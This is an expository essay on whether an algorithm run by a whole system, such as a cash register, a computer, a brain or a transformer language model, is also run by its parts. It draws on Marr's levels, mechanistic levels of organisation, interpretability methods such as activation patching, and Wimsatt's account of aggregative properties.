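# Whether a System's Algorithm Is Also the Algorithm of Its Parts

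## What does it mean for a system to run an algorithm?

An algorithm is a definite series of steps, with intermediate results, that turns an input into an output. Long division is one, and so is the procedure a navigation app uses to find the shortest route. Computers run algorithms because people program them to. Cognitive scientists also describe brains as running algorithms, and researchers who study artificial neural networks look for the algorithms that training has produced in them. All these systems have parts, such as nerve cells, transistors or the numerical units of a network, and much of the evidence about them comes from experiments on single parts. Experimenters, as much as philosophers, therefore need to know what a description of the whole system implies about its parts and what a finding about one part implies about the whole.

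### Functions and algorithms

Two systems can give the same output for every input but get there by different steps. The mapping from inputs to outputs is the function they compute, and the steps are the algorithm. For example, Princeton's textbook page *2.1 Elementary Sorts* describes two ways to sort a list. Selection sort finds the smallest item and exchanges it with the first entry, then finds the next smallest and exchanges it with the second entry, and so on to the end. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place among those it has already handled, as people often do with a hand of cards. Here is what each does to the list 3 4 2 1.

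| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 3 4 2 1 | 1 4 2 3 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Insertion sort | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 | 2 3 4 1 | 1 2 3 4 |

You could tell the two algorithms apart by stopping the machine after two steps, but not from the first and last columns alone. After two steps, selection sort has put 1 and 2 in their final places, while insertion sort has put three numbers in order, none of them in its final place.

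An observer who cannot look inside a system can still find indirect evidence of which algorithm it runs. Selection sort makes roughly n²/2 comparisons on a list of n items, while insertion sort makes only n − 1 if the list is already in order. On an ordered list of 1,000 items, that is about 500,000 comparisons against 999, so timing the sort would be enough to tell the two apart. Psychologists similarly infer mental procedures from reaction times and patterns of error, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying this approach to language models.

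Errors can also show that a system does not compute the function one had in mind. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model since surpassed by later ones, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A procedure that counts one by one and occasionally makes a mistake would be wrong about equally often in both cases, so ordinary counting is a poor description of what GPT-4 was doing.

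The line between one algorithm and another is less sharp than the sorting example suggests. Yanofsky (2006), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, groups together programs that express the same algorithm, and then groups together algorithms that compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no exact rule for grouping programs by algorithm can match what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 21 and 6, a version that uses division goes from 21 to the remainder 3, and stops because 3 divides 6. A version that uses subtraction goes from 21 to 15, to 9, to 3, then takes 3 from 6 and stops because the two numbers are equal. These could be two algorithms, or one algorithm at two levels of detail. Blass and colleagues point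 out that the difference disappears on a very simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes and divides by repeated subtraction. They also describe chains of small modifications, each too slight to count as a change of algorithm, that connect procedures nobody would call the same.

A claim about which algorithm a system runs is therefore incomplete until someone says what counts as one step, although selection sort and insertion sort are still easy to tell apart.

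### Marr's three levels

The best-known way to organize these descriptions comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr. In his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, he argued that understanding an information-processing system requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the other. The implementational level covers how physical material carries out that procedure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still calls this the standard approach.

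Marr's own example was a cash register, which at the computational level performs addition. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr argued that these conditions pick out addition. At the algorithmic level, the register might hold prices as decimal numerals and work from right to left. For 37 + 48, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, which makes 85. If it held the same prices in binary, as 100101 and 110000, it could still add columns and carry, but the intermediate results would differ, and the only carry would come at the left-hand end. This is why Marr put the choice of representation at the same level as the choice of procedure.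 At the implementational level, the decimal version might run on cogs or transistors, or be worked out by a child with a pencil. Marr also mentioned a tic-tac-toe machine built from a wooden construction set.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms compute one function, and many materials can carry out one algorithm, so neither the function nor the wiring diagram alone determines the algorithm. Marr's earlier paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* listed four levels rather than three, with an extra one at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms before any hardware realises them. Philosophers still dispute what kind of levels these are, but in the cash register example all three descriptions are of the whole register rather than its parts.

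### The parts of a brain, a computer and a transformer

A component here is a part that contributes to the behaviour being explained. The drawer of a cash register is a component when explaining how the register takes payment, but not when explaining how it adds. In a brain, the components could be single neurons (the cells that pass electrical signals to one another), groups of connected neurons, or whole regions such as the visual cortex. In a computer, they could be transistors, logic gates made of a handful of transistors each, the circuit that adds two numbers, or the processor that contains it. A programmer might instead list subroutines as the computer's parts.

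The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and its parts are mathematical operations. The network first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A stack of processing stages then revises that list, and a last step converts the result into a probability for every token that might come next. To write a whole sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

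A *layer* is one stage in the stack. Each stage contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and writers differ on whether to count the pair as one layer or two. In a transformer, a *neuron* is a single unit of an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed formula to produce one number. An *attention head* is a unit of an attention layer that moves information from one token's position to the same position or a later one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the heads in a layer work independently and in parallel, and that each head performs two separable calculations, one for where the information comes from and one for what the head passes on.

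The *residual stream* is the running total at each token's position. Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back in, so that

state after layer *n* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*.

The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a crowded channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (the numbers in its list), so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions that carry their results by about a hundred to one. Many components write to the same numbers, so it is hard to attribute any one number to any one component.

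A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a small example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the score of "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda note that real circuits are much messier, and that researchers usually test whether a set of components is enough for the behaviour, without claiming to have found the smallest such set.

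### Changing a part to see what it does

To find out what a component contributes, researchers change its activation while the network runs. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces on a given input.

Ablation means disabling a component, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later layers still receive some value in the component's place, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) prefers the neutral term "intervention" to "ablation", which suggests removal. The choice of value can change the result of the experiment, a difficulty that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) says researchers often leave implicit.

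An interchange intervention gives a component the activation it would have had on another input. Lincroft and colleagues describe an example with three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations as it outputs "Paris". In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the model outputs "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough, in that setting, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If the output is still "Rome", the difference was carried elsewhere.

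An interchange intervention is more selective than ablation because the researcher chooses what varies. Ablation may disturb any of the things the model represents about the Colosseum prompt, such as the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that it asks for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" to find where it processes the landmark. The exchange can also be very small. An example in the documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, swaps just three numbers between a prompt about the capital of Spain and one about the capital of Italy.

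Many papers call the same operation activation patching, but they use the related terms inconsistently. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes that "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" mean the same thing and treats ablation separately, whereas *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a type of ablation.

Such experiments can help show which algorithm the cash register runs. Suppose it adds by carrying, and one wheel holds the carry. While the register works on 37 + 48, someone sets that wheel to the position it would have for 31 + 42, which has no carry. The display should then read 75 instead of 85. A register that counted up from 37 one unit at a time would have no carry, and none of its wheels would behave this way across many sums. Roughly, then, a system runs an algorithm when its successive states match the algorithm's intermediate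 results and each state causes the next as the steps require. Formal accounts of implementation are attempts to define "match" exactly.

### From whole to part and from part to whole

If the experiments succeed and the register does add by carrying, does any wheel inside it add by carrying? If an attention head copies a word from one place to another, does the model complete the sentence by copying? These examples raise the general questions of whether we can infer a part's algorithm from the whole system's, and the whole system's from a part's.

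Logicians distinguish two errors in reasoning about wholes and parts. The fallacy of division is to assign a property of the whole to its parts without good reason. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives the example of a heavy chair, whose lining need not be heavy. The fallacy of composition is to assign a property of the parts to the whole without good reason. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an investigative team whose members are all excellent researchers but which may still be a bad team if they cannot work together.

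A fallacious inference can still have a true conclusion. The heavy chair may have heavy legs, and the team of excellent researchers may do excellent work. Some properties do seem to transfer reliably between parts and whole. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, for example, the chair is wooden. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst propose that a property transfers only if it is absolute, meaning that it involves no comparison with a standard, and does not depend on how the parts are put together. "Heavy" fails the first condition because a chair is heavy by the standard of chairs and a lining by the standard of linings. "Poisonous" fails the second because it depends on how the parts are combined. Table salt, for instance, consists of two poisonous elements but is safe to eat.

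They do not discuss algorithms, but their rule gives a first idea of what to expect. If an engineer rewired the gates of an adding circuit without removing any, the circuit could easily stop adding. Adding by carrying depends on how the parts are arranged, so under this rule we cannot infer, without further argument, that the wheels add by carrying because the register does, or that the register does because its wheels do.

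## Are levels of description the same as levels of parts?

When people say that a brain's algorithm is at a higher level than its neurons, they could mean either that the algorithm is a more abstract description of what all the neurons do together, or that the brain is a whole and each neuron is a part of it. These meanings are easy to confuse, which can lead people to mistake a discovery about one neuron for a more detailed description of the whole brain.

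### Two kinds of level

Scientists rank things by level in many ways. *Levels* (Craver 2015) recommends asking three questions about any ranking: what it ranks, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. In an army, majors rank above corporals because they give the orders. In a ranking by size, puffins and porcupines are on roughly the same level, and hydrogen and oxygen atoms are far below them.

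*Levels of realization* rank properties of a single thing. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, gives the example of a red toy truck, which also has a primary colour. The truck must have a primary colour if it is red, but it would still have one if someone repainted it blue. Philosophers say that the truck's redness realizes its having a primary colour, and both properties belong to the whole truck.

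Craver thinks Marr's levels all describe the same whole system, not its parts. The turning cogs of a cash register realize the carrying procedure, which realizes addition, but each of these describes the whole register at work. Which function a machine computes also depends on context, including what its numbers stand for. A machine that subtracts can also divide, because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference between two logarithms. If someone enters 3 and 1 and the machine returns 2, it has subtracted, provided the numbers stand for themselves. If they stand for base-10 logarithms, the same internal steps have divided 1,000 by 10 to get 100.

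On many accounts of causation, a cause has to be distinct from its effect, so one level of realization cannot cause another. Craver borrows an example from Churchland, about an old cookbook that apparently explained microwave ovens by saying that the excited molecules rub together and heat the soup by friction. But the heat of the soup consists in the motion of its molecules, so the motion doesn't produce the heat. Similarly, the running of the algorithm isn't a further event that the turning of the cogs causes.

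*Levels of mechanism* rank the activity of a whole against the activities of its working parts. According to Povich and Craver in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, one activity is at a lower mechanistic level than another if and only if the first is a component of the second. This means that whatever performs the first activity is part of whatever performs the second, and that what the part does contributes to what the whole does. The wheel that holds the carry is inside the register and helps it add, so the wheel's turning is at a lower level than the adding. The cash drawer is also inside the register but contributes nothing to the adding, so its opening and closing are not at a lower level than the adding.

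Craver's earlier work proposed that a part counts as a component if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. The carry wheel passes this test because turning it by hand changes the total, and entering a different sum can move the wheel. Povich and Craver treat passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for being a component. For example, the walls around the pistons in a car engine contribute to its running, although they do not change while it runs. An engineer can also disable a redundant part without affecting the whole.

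These levels apply only within a single mechanism. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron in a mouse is at a higher or lower level than a transistor in a phone, because neither is part of the other and they don't work together in a larger mechanism.

People confuse the two kinds of level partly because the usual diagram of a mechanism shows both, with the activity of the whole at the top and the activities of the parts underneath. Povich and Craver point out that if you compare the top with any one of the parts, you are comparing a whole with a part. If you compare it with all the parts, arranged and interacting as they are, you are comparing the whole with itself under another description. Their example is a mousetrap. Once the trigger has gone down, the catch has slid and the bar has completed its arc, the trap has fired, and nothing more needs to happen. The catch's sliding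 is only part of this, since the catch could slide in exactly the same way in a trap that had no bar and so caught nothing.

An algorithm's implementation therefore consists of all the relevant parts and how they are arranged. A detailed account of one part leaves out most of the implementation, however low-level the account sounds.

### One machine, both kinds of level

An electronic register that adds in binary has both levels of description and levels of parts. To add 37 and 48, it adds 100101 and 110000. Suppose it has six column adders, one for each digit, and each passes any carry to the one on its left. Each column adder contains two half-adders, which are circuits that add just two digits, and each half-adder consists of two logic gates.

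| Component | What does it compute? | By which steps? | What carries them out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole adder | The sum of two six-digit numbers | Add each column, working from right to left, and pass on any carry | Six column adders |
| Column adder | The sum of two digits and an incoming carry | Add the two digits, add the incoming carry to the result, then combine the carries | Two half-adders and an OR gate |
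| Half-adder | The sum of two digits | Check whether the digits differ (this gives the sum digit) and whether both are 1 (this gives the carry) | An XOR gate and an AND gate |
| AND gate | Whether both inputs are 1 | No smaller logical steps | Transistors or vacuum tubes |

Each row describes a single object in three ways, as Marr's levels do. The next row down describes one of that object's parts.

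In the left-hand column of 37 + 48 in binary, both digits are 1 and no carry comes in from the right. The first half-adder's XOR gate outputs 0 because the digits are the same, and its AND gate outputs 1 because both are 1. The second half-adder adds the incoming 0 to the sum digit and gets 0 with no carry. The OR gate outputs 1 because the first half-adder produced a carry. The result for the column is therefore 0, and the carried 1 becomes the first digit of 1010101, or 85.

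The question "Which algorithm does it run?" thus has a different answer in each row, and towards the bottom it hardly has one. The two gates in a half-adder work at the same time, so their work can only loosely be called a series of steps. An AND gate has no smaller logical operations inside it. Fuentes treats gates as basic components in the sense that an engineer who takes one apart will find electronics but no simpler computations.

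### How many times do Marr's questions apply?

The table applies Marr's scheme four times to one machine, roughly as McClamrock (1991) recommended in *Marr's Three Levels*. McClamrock thinks Marr failed to distinguish two kinds of change in description. One is a change of grain, as when we take a half-adder apart into gates. The other is a change in how much of the context we take into account. For example, a processor's instruction to store a number at a certain place in memory might set the carry digit from the last addition at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. We can describe the instruction by what it does locally or by the job it does for the program, without moving to a larger or smaller part.

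Marr's step from the computational level to the algorithmic level both breaks addition into smaller operations and switches from describing numbers to describing the symbols that stand for them.

McClamrock's remedy is to treat the number of algorithmic levels in each system as an empirical question. A brain might have none, or it might have many, like a computer running one program inside another. At each level, a researcher can ask about the structure itself, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its most basic operations work. The answer to the last question need not be physical. For example, a LISP program uses an operation that fetches the first item on a list, and more software may carry out that operation. Likewise, in the table, a pair of smaller adders carries out most of the column adder's steps.

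This makes some disputes look unnecessary. In 1985 the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that connectionist models, the neural networks of the time, merely implemented the algorithms that psychologists were describing. James McClelland and David Rumelhart replied that their networks were themselves at the algorithmic level, and so competed with Broadbent's model. McClamrock sees no point in arguing over which is the real algorithmic level, since a network could carry out the basic steps of one algorithm by running another. Every description still has to fit what the system does, and a device that overflows on anything above 7 is probably not worth describing as an adder.

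### Does the algorithm describe how the parts are organised?

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, agree with Craver that Marr's levels differ from levels of organisation, but they think researchers discover how a mechanism's parts fit together by working at the algorithmic level. They are interested in arrangements that give the same result whatever the parts are made of. In one such arrangement, two parts suppress each other. Models of gene regulation show that this can work as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls much lower. The modellers can work this out without knowing which molecules the parts are.

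Marr's levels differ from levels of parts, even if algorithms describe how parts fit together. For example, "X and Y suppress each other" is a fact about the pair. A biologist who studied only X would learn that it suppresses something, but presumably so do many molecules that aren't part of a switch.

In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik instead asks why an explanation should also mention the abstract arrangement, since any actual switch does what it does because of its physical properties. Zednik thinks Bechtel and Shagrir show that such arrangements make mechanisms easier to understand, but not that the arrangements produce anything beyond what the physical properties do.

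In Zednik's own reading of Marr, no two levels describe the same thing. The computational level covers what a mechanism does and why. The algorithmic level covers the operations by which it does this (*how*), and the implementational level covers the parts that perform those operations (*where*). For the cash register, "carry the 1" is an operation, and "the third wheel from the right" is a part. Psychologists often write models with components called filters or channels, but Zednik points out that these names nearly always describe jobs, so researchers still have to find what does the filtering in the brain.

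This reading is probably the closest to what experimenters do when they try to locate a step of an algorithm in a particular component. It also makes the two kinds of level easier to confuse, because the answer to a "where" question is the name of a part. Zednik explicitly keeps them separate, and suggests that researchers apply all three of Marr's levels at several levels of organisation. If we find the wheel that holds the carry, we know where one step of the register's algorithm happens. We can then ask what the wheel itself does, and how.

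### Does every level of parts have an algorithm?

In a blog post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, the philosopher of computation Gualtiero Piccinini lists a computer's processors, the arithmetic units inside them, the logic circuits inside those, and finally the gates. He says that at any of these levels one can ask what the system computes, what its algorithm is and how it is implemented. (The AND gate suggests that there may sometimes be no algorithm.) Brains also have many levels of parts, from large systems down to single neurons, and one can always ask what a part does and how it does it. But Piccinini denies that every part of a brain must therefore have an algorithm, and he criticises Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski for drawing that conclusion from the view that everything computes. A stomach, for example, processes food, and one can explain how without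 an algorithm.

Some parts of the brain seem to compute. Bechtel and Shagrir describe the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps move the eyes. It receives signals that encode how fast the eye should move and turns them into signals that encode where the eye should end up. This is mathematical integration. For example, an eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second has moved 10 degrees. Although the integrator is one part of a much larger system, Marr's questions apply to it directly. This does not show whether the individual neurons in the integrator run algorithms too.

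Harbecke (2020) argues in *The methodological role of mechanistic-computational models in cognitive science* that a satisfactory explanation of a cognitive system must describe several levels of its parts, as well as what several of those levels compute and how. He pictures this as a bookshelf, with the levels of parts as the upright back and Marr's computational and algorithmic levels as shelves attached to it. His example is how people choose between options of different value. Researchers have traced this to brain regions including the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, and some work suggests that it can be analysed in networks of cells or even single cells.

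That example shows that neuroscientists can study a decision at several levels of parts, but it doesn't establish that there is an algorithm to find at each level, which Piccinini would question. Harbecke also assumes that completeness is a virtue in an explanation, and acknowledges that this is controversial. *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) makes the more modest claim that cognitive neuroscience aims to integrate computational functions and physical structures across multiple levels. Someone can share that aim and still expect to find no computation at some levels.

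In his post, Piccinini also rejects a neat split between algorithm and implementation. Most machines can run only some algorithms, so to find out which one a machine runs, a researcher needs to know its components, what they can do and how they connect. He would replace the two levels with more or less detailed descriptions of intermediate processes at many levels of parts. His view fits the earlier point that it is hard to say what counts as one step. The word "algorithm" can still be useful, though, because the column adder's steps are clear enough once we decide to treat adding two digits as a single step.

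A related dispute is whether there are two hierarchies or one. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences* (2019), consider a view with two hierarchies, one of computations and one of physical parts, linked by implementation. The alternative is a single hierarchy that we can describe more or less abstractly. Fuentes thinks this is a false choice. We can work out an electronic half-adder's gates from its wiring diagram, but we can't work out from the gates whether the machine uses transistors or vacuum tubes. So the computational description is not wholly separate from the physical one, but it can fit more than one physical machine. The dispute may not matter much for inferences between wholes and parts, because a half-adder is part of a column adder on either view.

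A system can even run the same algorithm at two levels of parts. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Enthusiasts have designed blocks of 2,048 by 2,048 cells that each behave like one giant cell. A grid of these blocks also follows the rules of the Game of Life, taking one step for every 35,328 steps of the ordinary cells. In principle, someone could build larger cells out of the giant ones, and so on. Fuentes concludes that we can't always identify a computation with one particular level of a mechanism. Here we could correctly infer the small cells' rules from the giant cells' rules, but only because the designers made the blocks to copy the Game of Life.

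### Marr's levels in research on neural networks

Researchers who try to interpret neural networks have adopted Marr's levels to organise their methods. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), for example, assigns populations of neurons and single neurons to different levels. A reader could easily take this to mean that the algorithm belongs to populations and that single neurons only implement it.

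The number of neurons involved in a finding doesn't determine which of Marr's levels it belongs to. In the mechanical register, a single wheel holds the carry, which is an intermediate result of the algorithm. If an engineer replaced that wheel with ten, and there was a carry whenever most of them pointed up, the implementation would be different but the register would still add by carrying. Likewise, one neuron or several hundred could hold an intermediate result in a network. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a single neuron performs one of the steps.

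We can also ask Marr's questions about a single neuron. A neuron in a transformer computes one number from many by taking a weighted sum and applying a fixed formula, and a chip carries out the arithmetic. In McClamrock's terms, the neuron's operation is part of the implementation when we ask about the model's algorithm, and it has its own implementation when we ask about the chip. A population of neurons is still only part of the network, unless it includes everything the behaviour depends on.

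The assignment seems harmless, and probably useful, as a way of dividing up methods. Networks can spread information over many neurons, so someone looking for an intermediate result has good reason to start with populations. But the label can be mistaken for evidence. Suppose a researcher finds a population whose activity shows whether there is a carry when a model adds two numbers. Filing this under "algorithmic level" makes it sound as though the model adds by carrying. The finding is about one part of the model, though, and the later layers might never use the information.

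*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Ku and colleagues, also uses Marr's levels, but its evidence about how GPT-4 counts letters comes from the errors of the whole model. This avoids mistaking a part for the whole, but we can't infer from the errors what any particular component does. The same errors could occur if one component reliably counted one by one but the rest of the network failed to use its answer properly.

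## Why does a system's algorithm not carry over to its parts?

A cash register can add by carrying although no wheel inside it adds by carrying. The same is true of many other systems, for a reason that fits into five steps:

1. A system runs an algorithm when the algorithm's steps match what the system's parts do, organised as they are.
2. This match gives each part at most some of the steps.
3. A part runs the whole algorithm only if all the steps also match what happens inside that part.
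4. The match for the system depends on what each part contributes, and leaves open how the part does it.
5. So if we know only that a system runs an algorithm, we can't conclude that any of its parts runs it.

Step 2 explains that the parts usually don't run the system's algorithm because they divide the work, so none of them does all of it. This step has the clearest exceptions, since in some systems one part does all the work. But even a part that runs the whole algorithm needs the right internal processes, and we have to check for those separately.

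Many researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks start from a similar view. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a trained network as carrying out an algorithm in which different parts have learned different steps. On this view, nobody should expect to find the complete algorithm in one neuron or attention head.

### Three times four

The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a computer that multiplies *m* by *n* by adding *m* to zero *n* times. It has three registers, or places to store a number. M and N start with *m* and *n*, and A will hold the answer. The program sets A to 0 and then checks whether N is 0. If it is, the program stops. If not, it subtracts 1 from N, adds the number in M to A, and checks N again. For 3 × 4, the steps are as follows.

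| | M | N | A | Work of the adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 0 | None |
| After round 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 + 3 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 + 3 |
| After round 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 9 + 3 |

N is now 0, so the machine stops with 12 in A.

The machine multiplies by repeated addition, but the adder inside it only adds. The adder never receives the number 4. Its first four additions would be the same if the problem were 3 × 5, or if it were totalling a bill for four items at $3 each. These additions amount to a multiplication because N counts the rounds and the machine stops when N reaches 0, both of which happen outside the adder.

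The adder has its own algorithm, which is different from the machine's. In round 4, for example, it adds 1001 and 0011 (9 and 3 in binary) by carrying.

The adder is made of gates. Its right-hand column never receives a carry, so it needs only a half-adder. Over the four rounds, the column receives 0 and 1, then 1 and 1, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 1, so the half-adder's AND gate outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. These outputs are all the gate contributes to working out 3 × 4. The gate doesn't add by carrying or multiply by repeated addition.

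Block calls a part like this a primitive processor. A cognitive scientist can ask what it does, but how it does it is a question for another science, such as electronics. Two AND gates are computationally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if one is made of switches and an electromagnet and the other of a cat and three mice. Two multipliers can give the same outputs and still run different algorithms, but an ordinary gate has no intermediate computational steps, so it makes little sense to look for the machine's algorithm in a gate.

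The controller triggers the other parts in the right order. It is perhaps the likeliest part to have the whole algorithm, but it has only the order of the steps, not all their intermediate results. Its states would be the same for 5 × 4 as for 3 × 4, because the number of rounds depends only on N. But the running total in A would differ, going through 5, 10, 15 and 20 for 5 × 4. Programmers might still say that the controller runs the program, but it does so by directing the other parts, not by carrying out the whole algorithm itself.

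### Parts with too few states

We can sometimes show that a part doesn't run the system's algorithm by counting the part's states. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) requires the states of a computation to correspond one to one with types of physical state in the system that implements it. A part with two states therefore can't run an algorithm that needs four.

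Suppose a museum turnstile flashes a light for every fourth visitor. It has to distinguish four situations, which it could do with two cells that each hold a 0 or a 1.

| Visitors since the last flash | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The pair has four states, but each cell has only two, so neither cell can keep the count alone. When the left cell holds 0, the next visitor may leave it at 0 or change it to 1, depending on the right cell. The right cell flips with every visitor, so we could say that it runs a two-state procedure that tracks whether the number of visitors is odd or even, but this isn't the turnstile's procedure.

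In general, *k* such cells have at most 2^*k* states together, so leaving out a cell halves the maximum. Some computations are so simple that any part has enough states for them. Chalmers notes that every physical system implements a computation with only one state. A computer's screws therefore implement it too, but they would do so whether or not they were part of a computer.

Counting states can rule out that a part runs an algorithm, but a part with enough states may still not run it. If register A has four binary digits, it has 16 states, more than the five values it takes during the calculation of 3 × 4. But it only stores the running total, which other parts compute. Counting states also does little to exclude neurons in a language model, because a neuron's output can have up to 65,536 values if the computer stores it in 16 bits. A better reason to doubt that a neuron runs the model's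 algorithm is that it only takes a weighted sum and applies a formula.

Even a simple cell has far more than two physical states, since its temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing. But to run the turnstile's algorithm, those states would have to cause one another in the right pattern. Perhaps someone could build a cell like that, but the turnstile would work equally well without it, so we can't infer from the way the turnstile counts that its cells have that pattern.

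A more radical objection is that matches are too easy to find. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every computation of a simple kind, in which each state leads to a fixed next state. For example, we can describe a rock as alternating between A and B for seven minutes by using "A" for all the exact physical states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for the rest. If matches were this easy to find, the gates in the multiplier might run all sorts of algorithms.

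Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies to Putnam that a match must cover what the system would do from every state of the computation, including states it doesn't enter on this occasion. He found this condition still too weak for computations without inputs, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial would meet it. The multiplier is harder to match because it takes inputs and divides its states among several registers, and his preferred definition requires separate parts of the system to correspond to separate parts of the computation's state. If Putnam were right after all, a gate would run repeated addition for the same reason a rock does, whether or not the gate was inside a multiplier.

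### Adding up and fitting together

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, explains why some properties pass so easily between wholes and parts. He calls a property of a system *aggregative* if it depends on the properties of the parts but not on how they are organised. To be aggregative, a property has to pass four tests:

- It stays the same when we rearrange the parts or swap them for equivalent ones.
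- It changes only in amount when we add or remove parts.
- It stays the same when we take the system apart and regroup the parts.
- The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass passes all four, and is the only property in Wimsatt's table of examples that he counts as truly aggregative. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less space once the salt has dissolved. Wimsatt says that when a property is aggregative, the parts all have it too. A machine's parts all have mass, for example, although none has as much as the machine.

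Running an algorithm is normally not aggregative, because it depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose we rewire a half-adder so that the AND gate supplies the right-hand digit and the XOR gate the left-hand digit. The sum 1 + 0 now comes out as 10, which is binary for 2, and 1 + 1 comes out as 01, which is 1. Both gates still work, but the circuit no longer adds. Similarly, if we remove the part of the multiplier that checks N, the machine never stops. The multiplier also fails the last of Wimsatt's tests, because it depends on N stopping the adding when N reaches 0.

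The multiplier has some aggregative properties, such as the number of operations it performs. To calculate 3 × 4, it sets A to 0 once, checks N five times, subtracts 1 from N four times and adds four times, for a total of 14 operations. This total is the sum of the operations each part performs, regardless of their order. If the machine set A to 0 at the end instead of the beginning, it would still perform 14 operations, but the answer would be 0. So we can correctly divide the number of operations among the parts, but this doesn't tell us which algorithm the parts carry out together.

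Some properties look aggregative when we consider only certain arrangements of the parts. For example, three ideal amplifiers in a row that multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5 will together multiply it by 30, whatever their order. Here the whole amplifies and so do its parts. But Wimsatt points out that real amplifiers don't respond properly to signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order can matter. It can also matter if the circuit has parallel branches. And each amplifier contains components that we can't rearrange without ruining it. These components don't each do what the amplifier does, so it would be a mistake to infer from rows of ideal amplifiers that devices generally do what their parts do.

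Wimsatt calls a property *emergent* if it isn't aggregative, but he doesn't mean that it is mysterious. An electronic oscillator consists of an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates by itself, but engineers can calculate the oscillator's frequency from the properties of the parts and the way they connect. Povich and Craver give the everyday example of two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can do so alone. Similarly, we can fully explain how the multiplier works by describing its registers, adder and controller, even though none of them multiplies by repeated addition.

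The parts of a multiplier are easy to identify because an engineer chose them. Wimsatt, following the biologist Richard Levins, contrasts *composed* systems, such as an engineer's circuit, with *evolved* systems, whose parts developed together and may be hard to tell apart. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea that a neural network has one true division into parts, and recommends judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

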